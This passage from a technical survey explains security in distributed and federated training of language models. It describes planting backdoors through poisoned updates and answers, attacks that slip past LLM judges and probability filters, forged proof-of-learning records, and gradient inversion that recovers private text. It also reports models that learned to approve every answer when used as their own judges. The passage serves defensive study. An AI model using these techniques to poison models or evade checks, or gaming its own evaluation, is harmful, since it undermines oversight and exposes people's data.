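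Keeping the correct results secret from the nodes doesn't prevent the attack. The attacker can have the model answer each question many times and use the most common result, which is usually right once the model has learned the task. In the tests, this worked about as well as knowing the correct results.

### Two filters and the attack that passes both

A server can look for outliers among gradients and weights because they are numbers, but text has no obvious median. Filtering out answers with unusual scores would remove the rare successes that a model depends on while it is still learning. Blagoev and colleagues also tried a standard penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, but it gave little protection and slowed honest learning.

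They then tested two filters. The first works only if all the nodes have the same model. Each node runs an incoming answer through its own copy and checks that every token was among the 50 most likely at that point, since an honest node would never have picked any other. The second is a separate language model with 14 billion weights that reads each answer, writes a critique and accepts or rejects it. A rejected answer scores 0.

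| Poisoned answers | No filter | Probability check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant phrase | Nearly 100% of answers | Stopped | Stopped |
| False equation | About 90% | Not stopped | Spread for about 50 rounds, then faded |
| Attacker's code library | Just over 50% | Stopped | Stopped |
| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The probability check fails on the false equation because 5 is a wrong but fairly likely token after "2 + 2 =". According to Gensyn's *Hail to the Thief*, a summary of an earlier version of the work, the check detected only about 20 per cent of these answers. The check could be much stricter if the nodes published the random numbers they used and their machines all rounded in exactly the same way. Other nodes could then reproduce each answer token by token.

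The judge rejects most poisoned answers, but it also rejects many good ones. Blagoev and colleagues tested several versions of the judge on 100 poisoned answers of each kind and on correct solutions from the original dataset.

| Judge | False equations accepted | Irrelevant phrases accepted | Good answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion weights, with critique | 1.5% | 3.8% | 75% |
| 14 billion weights, verdict only | 19% | 86% | 95% |
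| 7 billion weights, with critique | 7.4% | 38% | 83% |
| 32 billion weights, with critique | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The version that caught the most irrelevant phrases also rejected a quarter of the good answers. A larger judge was better at mathematics but often missed the irrelevant phrase, perhaps because it mainly checked the calculations. Running a separate judge takes extra computing resources, but a node can't use the model it is training instead. When Blagoev and colleagues tried this, the models learned to approve everything, because training rewarded them for high-scoring answers but not for spotting bad ones.

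The attacker asks the shared model the same question 80 times and submits the longest correct answer. This answer gets past both filters because the model might well have generated every token in it, and its reasoning contains nothing false or malicious. A length limit would contain the attack, but the right limit depends on the task, and a strict one would also cut off honest answers to hard questions.

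None of these attacks was designed to get past a filter. Because the judge is a language model, an attacker could add text to an answer to make the judge approve it. Blagoev and colleagues mention this attack but did not test it. If every node uses the same judge, text that works on one node will work on all of them.

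## Checking that each node did the work it was assigned

Robust averaging, SENTINEL and the filters on generated answers all look for unusual results. Another approach is to check whether a node did its work. This matters most when an organiser pays strangers for computing power, because a node's operator can then get paid for skipping the training and sending invented numbers.

### Doing the work again

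The most direct check is to give two nodes the same job and compare their results. If both start from the same weights and use the same data, settings and random numbers, they should finish with identical weights. Nodes with different types of chip usually don't, because their rounding errors differ.

Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors, and chips of different designs split it differently, so two honest nodes can add the same numbers in a different order.

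If a checker accepts small differences between results, a dishonest node could hide false results within the tolerance. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removes these differences with a software library, RepOps ("reproducible operators"), that makes every chip add in the same order. Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, in which each number in the result is a separate sum. RepOps fixes the order of the terms within each sum but lets a chip work on many sums at once.

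This slows training down. A model with 1 billion weights took 67 per cent longer to train on a data-centre GPU and 374 per cent longer on a smaller, older one. Since at least two nodes must do every job, training on the data-centre GPU takes at least 2 × 1.67, or about 3.3, times as much GPU time as ordinary training.

### Settling a dispute

If the two results differ, somebody has to find out which is wrong. A referee with enough computing power to repeat the whole job would not have needed the nodes in the first place. Verde allows a much weaker computer to act as referee. The nodes send it hashes of their work, computed so that two different sets of weights practically never have the same hash. For a run of 8,000 steps, the procedure could go like this:

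1. Each node saves 20 checkpoints, 400 steps apart, and sends the referee a hash of each.
2. The referee finds the first checkpoint at which the hashes differ. The nodes still agreed 400 steps earlier, so they diverged somewhere in between.
3. Both nodes repeat those 400 steps, saving a checkpoint every 20. They then repeat the 20 steps in which they diverged, saving one after every step. This identifies the first disputed step.
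4. Each node lists every operation in that step, with hashes of what went in and what came out. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ.
5. If the nodes disagree about what the operation is or what went into it, the referee can decide from the model's design and the earlier hashes. If they disagree only about the result, it computes that one operation itself.

Each node repeats about 420 of the 8,000 steps, or 5 per cent. The referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. With 100 checkpoints at each level, the nodes would repeat only about 1 per cent of their work, but they would have to store several terabytes for a model with 8 billion weights.

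Verde guarantees the right result if at least one node is honest, so one honest node can prevail against nine dishonest ones that would win a majority vote. But if all the nodes are dishonest and send the same false result, there is no dispute to settle. One person with two accounts could easily arrange this if only two nodes were assigned the work. Arun and colleagues also warn that faults can be related, for example when several nodes use the same data centre.

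The published version of RepOps works only with one GPU per node and 32-bit numbers. Large models need many GPUs per node, and developers usually train them with lower-precision numbers to save time and memory. Arun and colleagues leave training on several GPUs to future work.

### Spot checks with deposits

An organiser can save most of this cost by checking only a random sample of updates and requiring a deposit from every node. Suppose a validator (a node that checks the work of others) repeats a share p of all updates. A node that it catches cheating loses its deposit S and earns nothing for the update. If a false update that goes unnoticed gains the cheat g, the average profit from cheating is

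(1 − p) × g − p × S

Cheating does not pay if this is negative, which means that

p × S > (1 − p) × g

If the validator checks 5 per cent of updates and a successful cheat gains $10, the deposit must exceed 0.95 × $10 ÷ 0.05 = $190. Checking 10 per cent would lower this to $90, and checking 1 per cent would raise it to $990.

The formula assumes that honest nodes always pass. If rounding differences caused 1 per cent of the checks on honest work to fail, a node that sent 1,000 updates would have a 39 per cent chance of wrongly losing a deposit at least once. The validator therefore needs either reproducible arithmetic or some tolerance for error.

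In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) considers deposits a workable alternative to proofs of correct computation. Validators still need a reason to keep checking when they rarely find faults, so some schemes offer them jackpots.

Deposits fail against an attacker who values the damage itself. If a backdoor in the finished model is worth $1 million to the attacker, instead of the $10 gained by ordinary cheating, the deposit would have to exceed about $19 million to deter it. With a deposit of $190, a single false update escapes checking 95 per cent of the time, and the attacker loses $9.50 of the deposit on average. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor with only one update when nothing limited the update's size. An attack that needs ten updates would still have a 60 per cent chance of escaping every check. An attacker who is caught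 can pay another deposit and return under a different name.

Long describes a benevolent version of this attack. If outsiders thought a run was dangerous, they could keep joining it and sending bad gradients, treating the lost deposits as the price of stopping it.

### Training records

A node can also keep a record of its training for a validator to inspect later. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that the node save its weights at regular intervals and note which examples it used in between. The validator starts from one saved set of weights, repeats the training up to the next, and accepts the record if its result is close enough to the saved one. To save work, it can check only the largest changes in each pass through the data, since a forger would probably need some big jumps to reach the final weights. Jia and colleagues intended the method for proving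 who had trained a disputed model and for checking untrusted nodes. They argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training honestly.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, disputed this. They altered training examples so that training on them seemed to produce whatever weights the forger wanted. However, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only if the forger could choose how far apart the saved weights were, and the validator decides that. They then found two attacks that need less computation and don't require the forger to control this spacing.

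The first exploits the tolerance for rounding. Suppose one weight has to go from 0 to 1 and the validator accepts errors of up to 0.01. Without doing any training, the forger invents 1,000 checkpoints, each 0.001 above the last, and claims to have used a learning rate close to zero. When the validator repeats any part of the claimed training, the weight hardly moves, so the result is only about 0.001 away from the next checkpoint and passes.

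The second attack exploits the choice of which changes to check. If the validator recomputes only the five largest changes in each pass through the data, the forger makes five large, genuine changes and invents the rest. Both attacks succeeded in tests on small image classifiers.

In a distributed run, the organiser could block the simplest version of the first attack by setting the learning rate in advance. But any tolerance in the check leaves a forger some room, and Fang and colleagues concluded that proof-of-learning can't be made provably secure without a better theory of how deep networks learn. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) aims only to make forgery unprofitable for a rational attacker. Like a deposit, this offers little protection against someone willing to pay to cause damage.

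Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, which relies on models partly memorising what they have just seen. The validator tests each saved version of the model on the examples the node claims to have used just before saving it. Unusually good results suggest the node did use those examples, but it may also have used others. Arun and colleagues regard both kinds of record as narrow in scope and suitable, at best, for low-value work.

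### Cryptographic proofs

In principle, cryptography offers the strongest check. A node attaches to its result a mathematical proof that it ran a particular program on particular data, and anyone can verify the proof without repeating the work or trusting the node. The check doesn't require a second node or an honest majority of nodes.

The obstacle is that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work being proved, according to Arun and colleagues. They cite about 15 minutes to prove a single training step, so proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years. The networks in such demonstrations are also tiny by current standards. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimates that proving a model with 13 billion weights produced a given 2,000-token answer would take roughly three weeks. These figures are from 2024 and early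 2025. The overhead has presumably fallen since then, but it would have to fall several thousandfold before anyone could use such proofs for a large training run.

### Checking generated text

Generated text is much cheaper to check than training. A model has to write one token at a time, but a validator with the finished text can run all of it through the same model at once, which is far quicker. Ong and colleagues designed TOPLOC to take advantage of this:

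1. After every 32 tokens, the node finds the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer.
2. It packs their values and positions into a proof of 258 bytes. The full activations for 32 tokens would take up about 262,000 bytes.
3. The validator runs the text through its own copy of the model and compares its activations with the proof.
4. It accepts the text if the differences are small enough.

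TOPLOC uses only the largest activations because rounding affects small ones more. In the tests, when honest nodes and validators used different GPUs or software, at most 28 of the 128 activations clearly differed in size. At least 67 did when the prompt included a hidden instruction to praise tacos in every reply, and almost all did when the node used a different model. The limit was 38, so TOPLOC made no mistakes in these tests. Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning or a very small change to the prompt to be harder to detect.

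Prime Intellect, which developed TOPLOC, used it in *INTELLECT-2* to check the answers that untrusted nodes generated for reinforcement learning. The method suits this kind of run because every node should be using the same known weights. But TOPLOC can establish only that the right model processed the text, so a node can have a smaller model write the answer, run it through the right model once and submit a valid proof. An attacker could presumably do the same with a poisoned answer. Preventing this requires a separate check on how the node chose each token, and the probability check that Blagoev and colleagues tested missed most false equations.

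### Paying for useful updates

Recomputation requires every node to follow exactly the same instructions, so a node that improved on them, for example by training on more data, would fail the check. Gauntlet, the system presented in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025), instead checks whether an update improves the model. It was built for permissionless runs, which anyone may join without approval, and runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in digital tokens.

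In each round, a validator does the following:

1. It checks that updates have arrived on time and in the right format, and that the nodes' copies of the model are up to date. Every failure cuts part of a node's score by a quarter.
2. It picks a few nodes at random and measures the model's error on some random text before and after applying a small part of each node's update.
3. It repeats the measurement on text that it had assigned to that node for training.
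4. It ranks the nodes it has tested and updates their long-term ratings with OpenSkill, a system for rating players in multiplayer games.
5. It selects the nodes with the best overall scores, and their updates go into the shared model with equal weight.

The score in step 2 is

score = error before the update − error after it

Suppose an update lowers the error on random text from 2.500 to 2.498 and the error on the node's assigned text from 2.510 to 2.505. The scores are these reductions, 0.002 and 0.005. Both are positive, so the update helps. The higher score on the assigned text suggests that the node trained on it. A node that copied another node's update would not score higher on its own assigned text than on random text.

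One comparison is weak evidence, so the validator keeps a running average of many. Each comparison counts as +1 if the node's update improves the model more on its assigned text than on other text, and −1 if it improves it less. An honest node's average rises over time, while a copier's stays near zero. The validator multiplies this average by the node's long-term rating, so a copier gets a low overall score even if the updates it copies are excellent. It uses ratings because raw scores vary greatly from round to round, even for the same node.

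Payment rises with the square of how far a node's overall score is above the lowest score. A node 10 points above the lowest earns 100 units, while ten nodes each 1 point above it earn 10 units between them. This discourages people from splitting their hardware among many accounts. But every selected update has the same influence on the model, so someone who cares more about influence than money could still benefit from having several accounts.

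Gauntlet also scales all the updates to the same length before averaging them, which prevents a node from replacing the model with one enormous update. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the system remains vulnerable to malicious behaviour that doesn't affect the scores, and to a bad update that enters the model before the node's score falls. In their first run, which trained a model with 1.2 billion weights, validators could test only five nodes per round, while 15 updates went into the model.

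### Covenant-72B

The main test of this approach at scale is Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues described in March 2026. On average, 24.4 nodes submitted updates in each round and the validator accepted 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20. At least 70 accounts contributed over the run. Nobody needed permission to join, but each node was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which excludes almost all home users.

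Each node trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, before exchanging updates. To keep the exchange short, it divided most of its weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each, heavily rounded, which made the updates more than 146 times smaller. It saved most of what it left out and added it to the next update. The exchange took 70 seconds on average over connections of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, so the nodes spent 94.5 per cent of their time training.

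The table compares the result with two models trained in data centres. The scores are the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contains no worked examples.

| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion weights) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge (science, hard) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (science, easier) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
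| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two, with fewer training tokens than either. The three models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distributed training. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, and the best models have improved greatly since then. Still, the results are good evidence that a changing group of nodes, which need no approval to join, can train a large and reasonably capable model.

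The results are much weaker evidence about security, because Lidin and colleagues report no test against a deliberate attack, such as adding a node that tries to plant a backdoor. They say Gauntlet rejects updates that seem poor or copied, but the participation figures do not show how many unused updates were dishonest and how many were late or surplus.

The benchmark scores would not reveal a backdoor, and Gauntlet's scores probably wouldn't either. A node could train properly on its assigned text but mix in a few hundred poisoned documents. Its update would still reduce the error on ordinary text, and more so on the assigned text, so the node could earn a high rating. Averaging with up to 19 other updates would dilute the backdoor, but the node could add it again in later rounds.

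Parts of the run were also centralised. The validator decided which updates entered the model, and all updates passed through one storage service, Cloudflare R2. In the earlier Gauntlet run, the validator with the most money at stake chose the contributors and told newcomers where to find the current weights. The organisers of Covenant-72B also adjusted the learning rate during training and did the final fine-tuning outside the network.

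### Watermarks that let nodes check the server

These methods all check the nodes, but *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) studies how a node can check the organiser. It considers a data owner who agrees to one use of a model and later suspects that the server's operator has used it for something else. The owner then has to show that the suspect model was trained on their data.

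The owner has a language model rewrite some training text, slightly favouring words determined by a secret key. A model that trains on this text picks up a faint preference for the same words. Anyone with the key can measure this preference and calculate a p-value, the probability that a model not trained on the text would show a preference at least as strong.

Huang and colleagues tested this with 30 nodes, two of which used watermarked text, and three models with up to 1 billion weights. When the server took a plain average, an existing watermark was easy to detect, with p-values below 0.00001 in all six tests. When it used RandEigen, a recent robust rule that removes updates that stand out in randomly chosen directions, the p-values were between 0.39 and 0.84, which is no evidence of a watermark. A dishonest server could therefore remove the owner's mark while appearing to defend the model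 against poisoning.

Their remedy, CamoMark, disguises the watermarked updates:

1. The node trains a private copy of the model on its own unmarked text to estimate what an ordinary update looks like.
2. It adjusts the embeddings of the marked words until the resulting update resembles an ordinary one. The words themselves stay the same.
3. It sends the disguised update, and the faint preference builds up over many rounds.

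With CamoMark, the p-values under RandEigen fell to between 0.004 and 0.046, all below the usual threshold of 0.05, though the highest only just. Each owner's marked text made up only 3.3 per cent of the data. When four nodes used watermarks and pooled their keys, the lowest p-value was about 5 in 100 billion. Further training or deleting small weights sometimes hid a single owner's mark, but not the combined marks of two owners.

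The watermark does not show whether any node trained correctly. Huang and colleagues' results are also worrying for anyone defending a model. Two nodes out of 30 influenced the model in a way the server was trying to prevent, even though RandEigen's guarantee covers that share of dishonest nodes. An attacker could presumably disguise a backdoor in the same way.

### Correct work on poisoned data

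Proof that a node computed correctly does not show that its training data were clean. Suppose an organiser assigns the same million documents to two honest nodes, and 250 of the documents contain a backdoor that someone planted on the web. Both nodes train as instructed and get identical weights, which include the backdoor. Verde has no dispute to resolve, a spot check finds no error, and a cryptographic proof would correctly confirm that the nodes ran the right program on the assigned documents.

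Such proof is still useful because it limits what a dishonest node can do. The node can no longer multiply its update by 100, edit the weights directly or train with its own settings. It can do damage only through the data, which Avent and colleagues suspected was the weaker form of attack. If the organiser chooses the data and the node must prove that it used nothing else, the node can't add poison either, though any poison already in the data remains.

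In federated learning, the nodes choose the data they train on. A hospital could publish a hash of its records before training and later prove that it used exactly those records, but this would not show whether the diagnoses were correct. A validator would need the records themselves to repeat the training, and federated learning is supposed to keep them inside the hospital.

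## Private updates, and why they are harder to inspect

When hospitals keep their own records, there is no central store to steal, and an intruder who takes over the server cannot alter the records. But the hospitals still send updates to the server, and an update can reveal the data used to compute it. Hiding the updates solves much of that problem, but it also deprives the server of the information it needs to reject poisoned ones.

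### How a gradient gives away its data

Take a single artificial neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds a number called the bias:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

Let c be the rate at which the model's error changes as this output rises. A small increase in w₁ changes the output in proportion to x₁, so the gradient for the three weights is (c·x₁, c·x₂, c·x₃). The gradient for the bias is c. Anyone who receives these numbers can recover the inputs by dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient.

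Suppose a hospital trains on one patient, aged 62, with a temperature of 38 and three previous admissions, and c is −0.5. The hospital sends −31, −19 and −1.5 for the weights and −0.5 for the bias. Dividing each weight's number by the bias's number gives 62, 38 and 3, which are the patient's details. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that a single example can be recovered this way from any network that begins with fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every input, unless the gradients are zero.

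A batch of examples is harder to recover, because their gradients are added together and the division gives a blend of the examples. But in many networks, a neuron outputs zero when the weighted sum of its inputs is negative, and an example that leaves it at zero adds nothing to its gradient. So if only one example in the batch activates a neuron, the division recovers that example exactly.

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extended this to records that never activate a neuron alone. If only record 1 activates neuron A, and records 1 and 2 both activate neuron B, the server recovers record 1 from neuron A, calculates and subtracts its contribution to neuron B, and recovers record 2 from the remainder. A server that followed the rules and only studied what it received recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the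 photographs in batches of up to 128. The method needs a fully connected first layer, which image networks rarely have, and an update from a single training step.

### From small pictures to private sentences

An attacker can also reconstruct private data by trial and error, which doesn't require a particular first layer. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) started with a random image, calculated the gradient it would produce in the shared model, and adjusted the image until its gradient matched the real one. The result was an almost exact copy of the private image. The method also recovered short texts with only a few wrong words. But the images were small, the batches held at most eight images, and the models had random weights.

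Geiping and colleagues made the attack work on large photographs and a trained 152-layer network. They matched the direction of the gradient and ignored its length, which shrinks during training. Some reconstructions were clear, but one of a black swan revealed almost nothing. When a node averaged its gradient over 100 images, several were still recognisable. For text, *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (2022) reports near-perfect recovery of a single sentence and worse results as batches grow.

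In these attacks, the server studies one node's update. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, showed in November 2026 that an ordinary participant can recover other nodes' sentences from the average of everyone's updates:

1. The attacker's node compares the shared weights before and after a round, which gives it the average update. It subtracts its own contribution.
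2. It looks for tokens whose embeddings changed. In many models, these are exactly the words that the other nodes used.
3. It builds candidate sentences from the list, preferring continuations that fit the gradient and read like normal text.
4. For each candidate, it calculates the gradient that the sentence would have produced. It keeps the sentence only if that gradient appears in the average at a consistent strength.
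5. It subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences and searches again, because the remaining ones are now easier to find.

In one test, four other nodes each trained a model with 160 million weights on 32 sentences from film reviews, cut to 16 tokens. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 sentences exactly and produced no false ones. The first pass found 51, and repeated subtraction exposed the other 49. When the test used emails from the energy company Enron, the attacker recovered 123 of 128, including people's names and telephone numbers.

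The best-known result is the recovery of 80.2 per cent of sentences from an average containing up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension, the number of values it uses to represent each token. Earlier attacks recovered no sentences exactly under such conditions. The figure almost certainly comes from a test on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, using 16 nodes each holding 64 sentences of 16 tokens, since no other setting in the paper has that ratio. The attack would then have recovered about 820 of 1,024 sentences.

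With the smaller model and 512 very short sentences, the attack's recovery rate fell to just over 40 per cent, and it approached zero with larger averages. The attack works fully only on models whose layers run their two main calculations side by side. GPT-2 runs them one after the other, and a reduced version of the attack for that model recovered only 38 sentences in 12 tests. However, changing the learning rate or the number of local steps did not stop the attack in any of 20 settings.

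### A server that sets a trap

A dishonest server can get more out of an update by choosing the weights that the node trains. In the neuron example, the server needs neurons that only one record in a batch will activate. In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021), Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues rescaled some of the weights so that most records would leave each neuron at zero. Using only the simple division, the server then recovered, without error, more than half of the photographs in batches of 100 and more than 65 per cent of the film reviews.

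The server needs a small sample of similar data to set this trap. It can attack chosen nodes in chosen rounds and train the real model with the rest, so the finished model may show no sign of the attack. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi designed a stronger version that recovered more than 90 per cent of batches of several hundred on many datasets.

*Robbing the Fed* (2021) describes a server that makes a small change to the model's design instead. *No More Guessing* (2026) describes an attack that does not change the design and needs no sample data, only the range of possible input values. The attack relies on nodes using whatever weights they receive. *TIGER* (2026) points out that nodes that can audit the model may detect such attacks, but a node that sees only one set of weights has little to compare them with.

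### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing any single update. Suppose nodes A, B and C are adding up their updates to one weight, which are 2, 5 and −1. Each pair shares a secret random number, called a mask, which one node adds to its update and the other subtracts. The masks are 7 for A and B, 4 for A and C, and 10 for B and C.

| Node | True update | Masks | Number sent |
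|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +7, +4 | 13 |
| B | 5 | −7, +10 | 8 |
| C | −1 | −4, −10 | −15 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The server adds 13, 8 and −15 and gets the correct total, 6. Real systems choose masks from a huge range, with numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a masked value on its own reveals nothing. If C drops out, the masks it shared with A and B no longer cancel and the server gets 21 instead of 7, so a practical system must let the remaining nodes remove the leftover masks. If A and B collude with the server, they can subtract their own updates from the total and learn C's.

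A dishonest server can get round the masks without breaking them. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes an attack in which the server sends different models to different nodes. In the example, the server sends A the real model, and B and C a model whose neurons always output zero. B and C honestly calculate a gradient of 0, so the secure total is 2, which is A's update. The attack works with any number of nodes.

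A less noticeable version alters only a few weights, such as two out of millions. The server makes the gradients for those weights zero for every participant except the target, whose gradients for them are non-zero only if its data contains a certain kind of record. The server can then test whether one hospital holds that kind of record.

Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues recommend checking that all nodes have received the same model, which the nodes could do by comparing hashes. That stops the server from singling out A, but the check also passes if every node receives the same malicious model. Secure aggregation cannot stop the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, because it uses only the average.

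### Noise with a guarantee

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a result, including the total of the updates or the finished model. It requires that the result would be almost as likely if one person's data were missing. In symbols, for any possible set of results,

probability with the data ≤ e^ε × probability without the data + δ

and the same must hold with "with" and "without" exchanged. Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and ε sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of a result by about 11 per cent. If ε is 1, they can make it 2.7 times as likely, and if ε is 10, about 22,000 times. The protected unit can be a single record or everything a node holds.

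Differential privacy limits the length of each update and adds random noise in proportion to that limit. RTAU's *privacy attacks in federated learning* (2024), a UK government blog post, describes it as the most comprehensive way to stop people from learning about the training data from a finished model. Secure aggregation does not provide this protection, because everyone eventually sees the total of the updates.

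Noise can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, noise that reduced a classifier's accuracy from 76.3 to 73.3 per cent was too weak to stop their attack. Noise with ten times the variance stopped it, but reduced accuracy to 45.3 per cent. The newer text attack seems more sensitive to noise. At every noise level Shrikanth and colleagues tried, the number of sentences recovered exactly fell from 100 to none. Limiting the gradient's length without adding noise made no difference. They did not measure how well the model still learned.

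The amount of noise in the average update depends heavily on who adds it. Suppose 100 nodes each add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to their own update. The noise partly cancels, leaving a standard deviation of 0.1 in the average. If a trusted server adds noise of 1 to the total instead, the average has noise of only 0.01, with roughly the same protection for the published result. Secure aggregation can achieve this without a trusted server, because each node can add noise of 0.1 to its masked update and the noise in the total still comes to 1.

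### The poisoned update that nobody can see

Suppose node C in the mask example is Byzantine and adds 99 to its update. The server gets a total of 105 instead of 6. That total may look suspicious, but the server can't identify the node responsible or remove that node's contribution. If C adds only 2, the attack will probably go undetected. Krum and the median can't help, because Krum measures distances between individual updates and the median sorts them, and the masks hide those updates from the server.

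If nodes add noise to their updates before sending them, honest updates spread further apart, and the possible error of a robust aggregation rule grows with that spread. The noise also makes a false update easier to hide.

One defence is to require each node to attach a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update is within a size limit. The server can then verify the limit without learning anything else about the update. Like norm clipping, this stops a node from multiplying its update by 100, but not from sending small false updates round after round. Touat and colleagues cite DP-BREM+, a system that combines such proofs with jointly generated noise. The amount of data each node must send grows in proportion to both the size of the model and the number of participants.

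A node can also split its update between several servers. If the update is 5, it might send 12 to one server and −7 to another. Neither number reveals the update, but each server can add up the numbers it receives from all the nodes, and the two totals together give the sum of the updates. The servers can also make comparisons jointly, which lets them apply a robust rule, though comparisons take far more work than additions. If the servers collude, they can recover every update, so two servers run by the same company offer little protection.

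Trusted hardware, like that used in Google's new system for Gboard, allows updates to be inspected inside a protected part of a chip. A program there can decrypt each update, apply any robust aggregation rule and release only the result. Participants have to trust the chip's maker and confirm which program is running.

The server can also compute on encrypted updates. Touat and colleagues cite Sable, which calculates a trimmed mean this way but relies on one powerful server that follows the rules. Other systems reduce computation by revealing some information about the updates. BREA reveals the distances between updates so that the server can run MultiKrum, and SHARE reveals the averages of small random groups. Both therefore leak something about the nodes' data.

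### Giskard in detail

Giskard, the peer-to-peer system by Touat and colleagues, finds the median by counting how many nodes have a value at or below a proposed midpoint. This avoids a computationally demanding sort. The counting relies on secret sharing, which splits a number so that only a large enough group can recover it.

Suppose a node answers yes, which counts as 1. It picks a random line that has the value 1 at zero, such as 1 + 3x, and sends the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3 to three committee members, who receive 4, 7 and 10. One value alone reveals nothing, but any two determine the line and so the answer. Another node answers no, which counts as 0, so it picks the line 0 + 5x and sends 5, 10 and 15. Each member adds its two values, giving totals of 9, 17 and 25. These lie on the line 1 + 8x, whose value at zero is 1, so the committee gets the correct number of yes answers without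 seeing either node's answer.

A dishonest node could try to share 1,000 instead of 0 or 1. To prevent this, the committee checks that b × (1 − b) is zero, where b is the node's answer, since this is true only if b is 0 or 1. The members calculate the product from their shares and reveal only the product. If it isn't zero, they replace the answer with 0. Each committee then passes its total up the tree in new shares. The top committee adds noise that its members generate jointly, and reveals the noisy total.

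Giskard needs a reliable way for nodes to identify each other, in addition to the assumptions described earlier, such as that fewer than a quarter of nodes are malicious. Touat and colleagues chose committee sizes that keep the chance of any committee having too many malicious members below about one in a trillion.

Finding the median of a single weight to limited precision, in ten rounds of halving, requires the busiest node to send and receive 392 gigabytes when there are 1,000 nodes and 10 per cent are malicious. With a million nodes, the figure is 1.99 terabytes, which would take more than four hours at 1 gigabit per second. By the paper's formula, traffic rises in proportion to the number of weights, so for a model with just 1,000 weights, the busiest of a million nodes would have to handle about 2,000 terabytes per training round. Most of this traffic comes from generating the noise.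 Touat and colleagues calculated the figures from their code and did not run a million machines.

Giskard puts less traffic on its busiest node than a simpler design in which one committee handles everyone's answers. With a million nodes, that traffic is 722 times smaller if 1 per cent of the nodes are malicious, but only about 14 times smaller if 20 per cent are. Giskard's total traffic is somewhat higher.

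Touat and colleagues measured accuracy by running the same median without the cryptography on 100 nodes, 25 of them malicious. The malicious nodes used an attack designed to push the result away from the honest average. The table compares Giskard's median with the trimmed mean and with CAF, a newer rule that repeatedly reduces the weight of suspicious updates.

| Images and how they were spread | Giskard's median | Trimmed mean | CAF |
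|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, nearly even | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Handwritten digits, very uneven | 18% | 47% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, nearly even | 57% | 48% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10, moderately uneven | 21% | 26% | 59% |

In the "very uneven" case, about half of the nodes drew at least three-quarters of their images from one class. Giskard's median failed badly there, and CAF did much better. But CAF uses calculations that would take too much computation on hidden values. The test was also harsher than a real attack on Giskard, because the attackers could see every honest update.

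Giskard did better when compared with systems in which each node adds noise to its own update. Touat and colleagues ran this comparison in a simulation with 11,850 nodes, 24 per cent of them malicious, and Giskard was the most accurate in 11 of 12 combinations of attack and privacy level. When attackers reversed the signs of their updates, it kept about 91 per cent accuracy, 56 points ahead of the alternatives at an ε of 10. Against the attack used in the table, it reached 63 per cent at an ε of 100, while the others reached 16 and 10 per cent. These privacy guarantees are weak, because an ε of 10 already allows a 22,000-fold change in probability and an ε of 100 gives practically no protection.

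### The European regulators' assessment

The European Data Protection Supervisor and AEPD were fairly favourable towards federated learning in their 2025 briefing, though the briefing is not a policy position of the Supervisor. Sending updates instead of records supports data minimisation, the legal principle of sharing no more personal data than a task needs. Each organisation can also more easily control who uses its data and prevent unlawful reuse for another purpose.

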